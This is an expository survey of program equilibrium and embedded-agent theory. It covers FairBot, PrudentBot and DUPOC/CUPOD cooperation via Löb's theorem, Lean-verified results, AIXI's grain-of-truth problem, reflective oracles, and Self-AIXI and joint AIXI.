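Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a proof that treats the two programs as separate, so they don't need to have the same code:

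| Line | What Peano Arithmetic proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B, and □B → A | Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does |
| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | This combines the two halves of line 1 |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both statements yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | This follows from lines 3 and 2 |
| 5 | A and B | This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4 |

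Each FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate. No line assumes that either program cooperates. Line 4 shows only that both would cooperate if mutual cooperation were provable, and Löb's theorem then implies that it is provable. The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection, because a FairBot defects when its search fails, not when it finds a proof of defection.

Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with a version of itself written in another programming language. The two FairBots don't need the same axioms either. One can search for proofs in a system with the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and the other in a system with the axiom that it is inconsistent. They still cooperate, because the argument above uses only what the two systems share.

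Critch uses this game to criticise causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Neither program's output affects the other's, so a causal reasoner would say that either could gain a point by printing "defect". But no program can defect against FairBot and have FairBot cooperate, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. The actions-only assumption fails because FairBot responds to what it can prove about its opponent's code before either program has moved.

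### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot fixes this by cooperating only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

PrudentBot needs an extra axiom to check the second condition. Suppose its opponent is FairBot. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. This requires proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. For this condition alone, PrudentBot therefore searches for proofs in a stronger system called PA+1,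 which adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot then passes the second condition, and the first leads to the same loop as between two FairBots, so both programs cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with itself.

The table gives the payoff to the program on the left, assuming no limit on proof length. The payoff is 2 if both programs cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if only the program on the left defects, and 0 if only its opponent defects.

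| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CliqueBot | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot needs a test like the one against DefectBot because FairBot and a program that always cooperates can both provably cooperate with PrudentBot. It can't distinguish them by how they treat it, so it has to check how they would treat a third program.

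PrudentBot defects against an opponent that always cooperates, which could be seen as exploiting it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* addresses this objection with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect other people, although going out would help the virus to spread. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by going out. The example works because the virus doesn't respond to predictions about its host, and because few people care about a virus's welfare. It is less persuasive when the trusting program belongs to another person, who gets a payoff of 0 instead of 2.

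No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because a designer can always write an opponent that punishes some feature of a program's code or behaviour. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with programs that always cooperate and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot.

### A limit on the length of proofs

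FairBot as described so far can't run on a computer, because a search through all possible proofs never ends if the right one doesn't exist. Slepnev's 2010 version already limited proof length, but it still needed a version of Löb's theorem that works under such a limit, which Critch proved.

Let FairBot with limit k search only for proofs of at most k characters, and write □ₖp for the statement that p has such a proof. In Critch's theorem, p(k) is a statement that depends on k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". In the case that matters here, the theorem is:

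If the system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

Two FairBots meet the condition because they cooperate if there is a proof within the limit k that they will. They therefore cooperate if k is large enough. Otherwise, neither finds a proof and both defect.

The proof fits within the limit of k characters because one general proof, of fixed length, covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular k adds a number of characters roughly proportional to the number of digits in k. Raising the limit from a million to a billion characters adds only three digits each time the proof mentions the limit, so the limit soon outgrows the proof.

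Critch extends the result to pairs of programs with different code and different limits. Each program must cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates, and it must allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code. Any two such programs cooperate if both limits are high enough.

How a program is written matters again when FairBot can only search for proofs up to a certain length. If a program always cooperates but its code is so tangled that the shortest proof of this exceeds the limit, FairBot defects. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it rewards programs for being easy to understand as well as for cooperating.

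Nobody knows how high the limit has to be. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with a simple proof system and two specific programs, then finding the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

### Cooperating or defecting by default

Critch and colleagues use the name DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") for FairBot with a limit. They compare it with CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

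CUPOD seems the friendlier of the two. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so it never defects against a program that cooperates. But it is easy to exploit if its limit on proof length is low. A limit of 10 characters is too short for a proof that DefectBot defects, so CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

Two CUPODs with a high limit defect against each other and get 1 each, while two DUPOCs cooperate and get 2 each. This again follows from Löb's theorem. Let p be the statement that CUPOD defects against its copy. If p has a proof within the limit, CUPOD finds it and defects, which makes p true. The bounded version of the theorem then implies that p does have such a proof, so both copies find it and defect. A program's move against a copy of itself therefore depends on which kind of proof makes it depart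 from its default, rather than on the default itself.

Critch and colleagues also study CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each needs such a proof about the other first. CIMCIC and DUPOC also cooperate with each other.

The results also hold for programs that act at random. Suppose a program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and defects if it can't. With a high enough limit, two copies both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or 90% if q is 0.95. If their random draws are independent, this rises to q², or just over 90%.

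Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations could use the same logic. Two organisations would inspect each other's rules, culture and staff, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The prediction would come true without a contract or penalty, because each organisation already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. The researchers advise organisations that expect to reveal their inner workings to adopt DUPOC-like policies first, since greater openness could lead two CUPOD-like organisations to defect.

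This advice is more speculative than the theorems. The proof requires reasoners that can represent their own chains of reasoning and the resources each chain requires. Critch and colleagues expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities, but don't show that organisations do. They also leave open whether there is a more intuitive proof of Löb's theorem that is closer to the signed statement.

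### Checking the results by computer

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, so researchers have begun to check them in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers nine programs. The researchers proved the 45 results for pairs of these programs by hand, and an AI system then proved 40 of them again on its own.

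Duclaux and colleagues, whose experiment on collusion used the same kind of programs, built a larger version with about 159,000 lines of Lean. They designed the definitions and the statements to prove, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. About 96,000 of the lines prove one ingredient of the bounded theorem, that the system can verify its own proofs with a limited amount of work. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the theorem.

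Duclaux and colleagues also settle what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it by symmetry, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in a program's code doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues use a proof system that treats the two moves alike, so swapping them throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DUPOC and CUPOD are mirror images, so they must then make opposite moves. DUPOC can't cooperate while its opponent defects, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0, whatever their shared limit.

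Critch and colleagues describe DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a high enough limit, DIMCID defects against every program. This corrects Critch and colleagues' claim that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" also has a proof, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. Since a proof that DIMCID defects would lead it to defect, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, whatever the opponent's code.

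Some pairings remain unsettled because they depend on proving that a search has failed. Suppose DUPOC plays a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. This program cooperates with DUPOC after its search fails. To cooperate in return, DUPOC has to prove within k characters that a search through proofs of up to k characters found nothing.

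A proof like this can't always fit within the limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this using a program that searches for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate, contradicting the proof it had found. The search must therefore fail, and the program defects. If a proof of this failure always fit within the limit, the program would have the proof of its own defection that it was searching for. For DUPOC, whether such a proof fits depends on an open question about how long a proof a system needs to show that it has no short contradictions. Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 and trace the other nine to this question.

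PrudentBot runs into the same problem. It has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but an opponent such as FairBot does so only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* says that all its theorems should hold for limited proofs "with the right parameters". Duclaux and colleagues define a PrudentBot that uses the same limit for both of its searches. This PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with DUPOC if the proof that the search fails fits within the limit. Otherwise, both pairings end in mutual defection. PrudentBot's results in the table above are therefore certain only when its searches have no limit.

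When the eight programs in Duclaux and colleagues' population simulations could read each other's full code, all 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. Programs that always cooperate also survived in most populations, although they would be easy to exploit on their own. When the researchers added one program that defects only against DUPOC and another that defects only against CUPOD, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5%. These figures assume that the disputed proofs of failure don't fit within the limit. If they do, 95.9% of the original populations reach full cooperation.

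### Proofs against simulations

A designer who submits a proof-based program might face a simulation-based one. Oesterheld shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the two kinds can cooperate. In his example, the proof-based FairBot plays against the grounded program, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result.

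If there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates. The grounded program then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move. So the existence of a proof that the grounded program cooperates would lead it to cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so FairBot finds it and both programs cooperate.

PrudentBot needs an adjustment to cooperate with the grounded program. When ε is 5%, the grounded program cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so PrudentBot can't prove that this program always defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 1.10 on average, while the grounded program gets 0.95. If PrudentBot instead requires only that its opponent defect against DefectBot at least 95% of the time, both cooperate and get 2.

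With this change, any two of FairBot, PrudentBot, CIMCIC and the grounded program cooperate and are in equilibrium if ε is below one half, given the payoffs used here. The two designers therefore don't have to agree on a method in advance, as long as neither chooses CliqueBot. But Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on proof length, so the open question about PrudentBot applies to these results too.

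### The cost of finding proofs

Critch and colleagues describe programs that try every string of characters in alphabetical order and check whether each one is a valid proof. With 50 possible characters, there are about 10³⁴ strings of just 20 characters, so no computer could finish a useful search this way. Duclaux and colleagues work out each outcome by proving what their programs' searches would find, instead of running them.

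Oesterheld has argued that simulation is more efficient for this reason. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If two DUPOCs start with the known proof of mutual cooperation, they can check it and cooperate in a fraction of a second. That proof depends on the details of both programs, so designers would have to follow a common standard or use a search method that can adapt the proof. The more freedom designers have in writing their programs, the longer the search is likely to take. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two copies of DUPOC could cooperate on an ordinary computer, using existing software for finding proofs.

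Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need degrees of confidence instead of proofs. One method, logical induction, gives each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, like a share on a stock market. The price works like a probability and changes as new proofs appear. The prices must not let any trader with limited computing time make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent could use the price of "my opponent cooperates" as its confidence in that statement long before anyone proves or disproves it.

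### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to make a bad choice when it reasons about its own code. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, is the standard example. It takes the $5 if it can prove that this earns more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let p be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The agent can reason as follows:

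1. Suppose that p has a proof. I will find it and take the $5.
2. I will then get $5, so the first half of p is true.
3. I will not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. A proof of p would therefore make p true, or □p → p.
5. By Löb's theorem, p has a proof.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Every step is valid, and p is true. The mistake is in the agent's decision rule, which treats "if I take the $10, I get nothing" as information about what the $10 is worth. DIMCID goes wrong in the same way. It defects because of an "if … then" statement about cooperating that is true only because it defects.

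One repair, sometimes called playing chicken with the universe, adds a step before the main search in which the agent immediately takes any action it can prove it won't take. Suppose the agent could still prove that taking the $10 earns nothing. It can also prove that taking the $10 earns $10, and together these imply that it won't take the $10. The agent would find this proof in the new step and take the $10, which would make the proof's conclusion false. A system that proves only true statements therefore can't prove that taking the $10 earns nothing. If proofs have a length limit, the new step needs a slightly higher limit than the main search. The repair also requires the agent to prove what taking the $10 really earns, which is easy when the bill is on a table but often impossible when the payoff depends on another agent.

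Another repair is to have the agent look for a proof that some action leads to the best possible payoff. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it tries the next-best payoff. Here it proves that taking the $10 earns $10, and takes it. The agent acts only on statements about the action it then takes, so the "if" part of each statement is always true. CIMCIC avoids DIMCID's mistake in the same way, because it responds to a proof about cooperating by cooperating. But an agent in a complicated world can rarely prove that an action leads to a definite payoff.

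The agent could also choose at random on rare occasions, so that it can never prove that it won't take the $10, but it would then sometimes take the worse bill. Random choices can also mislead it when others respond to its policy, as they mislead the learner in Newcomb's problem.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't solve the problem. An agent that almost always takes the $5 has almost no experience of taking the $10, so it can keep a mistaken belief about what the $10 is worth.

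## AIXI agents that must predict each other

The programs in a program game can read each other's code before they move, but a reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn about other agents from its own percepts. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the standard model of an ideal learner of this kind. It can learn to predict any computable environment, but that guarantee doesn't cover an environment containing a second AIXI.

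### How AIXI learns and plans

AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate. It combines their predictions into a weighted average, called a mixture:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

Here h is the history, a is the latest action, e is the next percept, and w(ν | h) is the weight of environment ν. Before any percepts arrive, this weight is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates ν. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's therefore starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. These starting weights form a universal prior. After each percept, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to that percept, then rescales the weights.

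To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead through all possible sequences of actions and percepts. It uses ξ to average over the percepts and assumes it will take the best available action at each of its later turns. No program can carry out this calculation, so AIXI is a theoretical standard that real programs can only approximate.

Program length depends on the programming language, and the choice of language can matter a lot. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, proves that every computable policy, even one that does nothing, is nearly optimal under some universal prior. An AIXI built on one universal prior can also score close to zero under another.

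In line with the absent-agent assumption, AIXI's actions enter each environment program as an outside input.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Suppose that AIXI plays against a second AIXI. The second agent's moves are part of the first agent's environment, so the first agent needs a hypothesis that generates them. Each of its hypotheses is a program, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment these programs describe. Unless the second AIXI happens to behave in some simple way, the first agent therefore gives the true environment a weight of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

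An agent has a grain of truth if its prior gives positive probability to the world it is in, including the other agents there. It is hard to give two agents a grain of truth about each other, because adding the second agent's policy to the first agent's hypotheses changes the first agent's mixture and therefore its best policy. The second agent then needs a hypothesis for the new policy, which changes the second agent's best policy in turn, and so on. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best policies for agents that are unsure which members of the class they face.

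Some small classes of policies contain a best response to any belief about which policy in the class the opponent is using. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each policy cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, and then defects for ever. An agent's best response is to cooperate until an early defection by the opponent seems likely enough, and then defect first. Two such agents either cooperate for ever or both defect from some round onwards.

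Adding tit-for-tat to this class destroys the property. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives 90% probability to an opponent that always defects and nearly all the rest to tit-for-tat. With the usual payoffs, its main options have these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Cooperate first, and continue only if the opponent cooperated | 1.01 |
| Always defect | 1.02 |
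| Defect first, then cooperate from the second round if the opponent cooperated in the first | 1.09 |

The best plan protects the agent against a likely defector and cooperates if the opponent turns out to be tit-for-tat. This plan is neither tit-for-tat nor one of the original policies, so the class has to grow again. An agent that expects to meet an opponent with this plan may then need another policy.

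A policy class can be too small or too large to help. A class that contains only the policies of one Nash equilibrium has a grain of truth, but it leaves the agents nothing to learn. The class of all possible policies is so large that no prior can give every member a positive probability.

### What a grain of truth guarantees

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem in 1993 and proved a theorem that shows why it matters. Their players repeat the same game for ever, see every move, and know their own payoffs but not each other's. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to those beliefs. If every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, then from some point on their play closely resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a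 small amount ε by switching strategy.

The main step is an inequality. If the true world μ has a starting weight of w, then for every history h

ξ(h) ≥ w · μ(h)

If w is 1/1,000, the mixture must give every history at least a thousandth of its true probability. Suppose the mixture gave each of ten moves only half its true probability, with nothing to offset these errors. It would then give the whole history 1/1,024 of its true probability, which the inequality rules out. Large errors must therefore become rare, and the players learn to predict each other along the path they actually follow.

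The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor above one half, permanent cooperation and permanent defection can both be equilibria.

For two decades, it was unclear whether any large class of strategies could meet the theorem's condition. The difficulty is easiest to see in matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other if they differ. A predictable player loses, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to randomise evenly. But a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless both options look exactly equal in value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that adding small random amounts to the payoffs breaks such ties almost surely, so rational players stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. John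 Nachbar also proved impossibility results in 1997 and 2005.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives a program answers it couldn't compute alone. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions of the form "Does program T, on input x, output 1 with a probability greater than p?" T may itself consult the oracle, so the oracle has to answer questions about the effects of its own answers.

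The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. If a program may run forever without any output, the oracle can divide the missing probability between the possible outputs, as long as its answers are consistent with each other.

The freedom to answer at random removes the paradox that self-reference would otherwise cause. Consider a program that asks whether it outputs 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies:

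| Oracle's answer | Program's output | Does the answer follow the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Always 0 | No, because the probability of a 1 is zero |
| Always no | Always 1 | No, because the probability of a 1 is one |
| Yes or no with equal probability | 0 or 1 with equal probability | Yes, because the probability of a 1 is exactly one half |

An agent can use the oracle to predict another agent without running it. The first agent asks whether the other will cooperate with a probability above one half, then, depending on the answer, above one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range of about 0.001. Two agents can predict each other this way without the endless chain of simulations that occurs when two programs each run the other.

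The oracle also helps an agent choose between two actions, α and β. Let V(α) and V(β) be their values on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · (1 + V(α) − V(β))

and asks whether this probability is above one half. The answer is yes if α is better and no if β is better. If the two are exactly equal, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent acts on the answer. In a single round of matching pennies, the only consistent answers make each player choose each side half of the time. Neither player has a motive to randomise, but the oracle randomises for them.

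### What the oracle makes possible

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* considers the class of environments that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can generate, which includes every computable environment. A program with the same oracle can also carry out the best policy for a suitable prior over the class, so the class includes environments that contain other agents following such policies. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the full argument.

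No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate at least one of them more and more closely. It lists all possible questions and keeps rounded answers to the first k. It tests these answers by running the programs concerned for k steps, then moves on to k + 1 questions, and backtracks if it finds no consistent way to continue. Every answer eventually settles, although nobody can tell when. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is a better result than anyone has shown for the original AIXI, so giving the agent a larger set of hypotheses has made it easier to approximate.

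The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's convergence follows immediately. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), who include two of the three researchers behind that paper, found in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that it had neither constructed the necessary class of strategies nor proved the claim. They do both, and they remove the requirement that each player know the others to be Bayesian.

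This class of strategies avoids the impossibility results because of how the oracle handles ties. Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomising strategy plays with at least some minimum probability. The oracle allows randomising strategies that have no such deterministic counterpart. Foster and Young's argument needs arbitrary random changes to the payoffs, which this class doesn't allow. The oracle can also influence the players' exact beliefs enough to make two options equal in value.

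Agents that don't know which game they are playing may still play badly. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives an example in which one matching-pennies player repeats heads, heads, tails while the other always shows heads. The first player wins when the coins match, so it wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing its routine, but each has a prior under which any change is almost certain to bring zero reward forever. Both priors contain a grain of truth, but because neither player tries a change, neither finds out how wrong its prior is about the alternatives.

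Thompson sampling solves this problem. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again, so it tries actions that a cautious Bayesian agent would avoid. If all the agents use Thompson sampling with the same oracle, the probability that each is playing an approximate best response tends to 1 in any computable game, even if they don't know at the start that other agents exist.

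The shared oracle is the least realistic part of the theory. There are many reflective oracles, and the proofs require all the agents to use the same one. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Correct predictions, same defection

Suppose two copies of such an agent know they are in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and cannot communicate. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other copy does. Dividing the payoffs by 3 to fit a scale from 0 to 1 reduces this advantage to ⅓. The program that the agent describes to the oracle therefore outputs 1, for "defect", with probability ½ · (1 + ⅓) = ⅔. This is above ½, so the oracle must answer yes and the agent defects.

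The agent's copy goes through the same calculation. Each correctly predicts that the other will defect, and both defect, getting a payoff of 1 each. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves more generally that agents with full knowledge of each other's policies play a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. More accurate predictions can't help, because defecting looks better to each agent whatever it predicts the other will do.

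With the reflective oracle, an agent's hypotheses can include other agents as powerful as itself, but the agent still treats its own action as an outside input. It keeps the no-news assumption even when the other player is its exact copy.

### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI is a variant of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a model of how programs such as MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, turn the results of planning into habits. Self-AIXI has the usual mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture, ζ, over policies that it might be following. It updates ζ on its own past actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest value, assuming that it will act as ζ predicts from then on.

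AIXI assumes that it will act optimally at every later step, which requires a huge search. Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead. If the best action improves on its usual behaviour, that action enters its record, its self-model ζ gives such improvements a higher probability, and its next choice builds on them. Catt and colleagues compared simple approximations of the two agents in five environments, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two.

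Self-prediction can also reveal problems that AIXI overlooks. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms because its plans always assume that it will behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it tends to misbehave there.

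Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's, but the proof relies on two assumptions, one of which is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers. This is the grain-of-truth problem again, with a single agent. They gave no example of a suitable class of policies, but Wyeth and colleagues later built one with reflective oracles.

The other assumption is that the agent can judge accurately enough what would happen in situations it has never entered. Wyeth argues that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, and illustrates the problem with an agent that wants to reach another island. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent gives itself less than a 50% chance of choosing to swim, it stays on the shore and never learns that it would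 have swum. AIXI would jump in, because it assumes it will behave well. Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a clearer one, that the agent almost fully trusts itself to follow its policy, but later found an error in the proof.

Random exploration removes the need for this assumption. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove that if Self-AIXI occasionally picks an action at random, its policy eventually comes close to the best one, within a margin that depends on how often it explores. The result compares the agent only with the best that is still possible given its history, so an agent that drowns as a result of exploring still meets the standard.

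Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI, which has no model of the environment. Instead, it predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. In their theorem, AIQI explores in at most one step in a thousand to come within 0.1 of the best value at a discount factor of 0.9. The reward it predicts depends on its own later choices, so it needs a grain of truth about itself even when no other agent is present, and reflective oracles can again provide one. Several AIQI agents with a grain of truth end up in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

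Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, but Meulemans and colleagues still class it as decoupled. It learns about itself from its actions and about the environment from its percepts, and keeps the two sets of beliefs separate. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, a possible action counts as evidence about what the agent will do later but not about what a copy in another room is doing now, so Self-AIXI has no new reason to cooperate with the copy.

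### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct way to put AIXI inside its world. Their joint AIXI has one universal mixture over whole histories, so each hypothesis has to predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The weight of hypothesis νᵢ, once the agent considers taking action a after history h, is

wᵢ(h, a) = wᵢ · νᵢ(h, a) / ξ(h, a)

If one hypothesis gave an action a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, Joint AIXI multiplies the odds of the first against the second by nine when it takes that action. In AIXI, only percepts can shift the weights this way. Joint AIXI therefore reasons evidentially, and its beliefs are coupled because learning about its own policy changes what it expects of the environment.

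Researchers had usually assumed, without proving it, that an agent like joint AIXI would fail, because none of its hypotheses can reproduce the calculation that chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and ask whether the agent still learns to predict its percepts.

Joint AIXI can fail even in a very simple environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. AIXI learns this easily because one of its hypotheses is exactly this rule, which always predicts the reward correctly. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI's guarantee doesn't carry over because a hypothesis in the joint mixture also loses weight when it predicts the actions badly. A hypothesis that has the reward rule right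 but gives each action probability 1/2 loses half its weight at every step compared with one that predicts the actions perfectly.

Some programs in the universal mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one. If the agent rescales them to add up to one, its predictions become correct in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

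The negative result is also weaker than it may look, because the harmful sequences of actions are uncomputable and nobody has shown that joint AIXI would ever produce one. In the example, the best policy is to choose 1 every time. That sequence is computable, and the agent's predictions become correct when it follows it.

Adding a reflective oracle removes the difficulty entirely, because the agent's own policy is then one of its hypotheses. Wyeth calls the resulting agent self-reflective AIXI. He also argues that, with the oracle, a joint mixture and Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures assign any history the same probability up to a constant factor, so Self-AIXI can roughly learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't.

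A constant factor matters less and less over a long series of games. An agent playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself has no earlier rounds to learn from, so its choice depends heavily on whether its prior links the two moves. Wyeth expects that a self-reflective agent facing copies of itself would need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, which he has not yet studied.

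## Agents that predict their own actions as part of the world

Wyeth and Hutter asked whether an agent that predicts its own actions along with its percepts can learn at all. Meulemans and colleagues at Google, who reached the same idea independently, studied what several such agents do when they meet. They showed that two copies of one agent can come to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without reading each other's code or knowing at the start that they are copies. Whether they cooperate depends on the prior probability they assign to being alike and on whether they treat their own actions as evidence.

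### Hypotheses that include the agent

A universe, written λ, is a hypothesis that generates the whole history, including the agent's own actions. It has two parts. The agent part, λ(a | h), gives the probability of the agent's next action a after history h, so it is a policy π. The environment part, λ(e | h, a), gives the probability of the percept e that follows, so it is an ordinary environment ν, which may contain other agents.

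An embedded Bayesian agent gives each universe a weight w(λ) and updates the weights twice at every step:

After its action: w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

After the percept: w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

Here ρ is the weighted average of all the universes' predictions. A dualist Bayesian agent makes only the second update to its beliefs about the environment.

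Updating on its own action can change an agent's predictions even when the action affects nothing. Suppose an agent considers two universes equally likely. In the first, it presses the left button with probability 0.9, and a green light comes on with probability 0.9. In the second, both probabilities are 0.1. The button doesn't affect the light in either universe. But after pressing the left button, the agent infers nine-to-one odds that it is in the first universe, so it expects a green light with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A dualist agent that keeps only the environment parts of the same two hypotheses expects a green light with probability 0.5, whichever button it presses.

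Meulemans and colleagues have their agent plan with ρ(e | h, a), its prediction given that it has taken the action. They call the policy with the highest value under these predictions the embedded best response. Planning this way follows the action-evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues. Meulemans's team chose this rule because it allows new forms of cooperation, and because language models and similar networks learn such conditional probabilities, not the effects of outside interventions.

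Like any evidential rule, this one requires every action to have a positive probability. The team calls this condition a grain of uncertainty, and a single universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet it.

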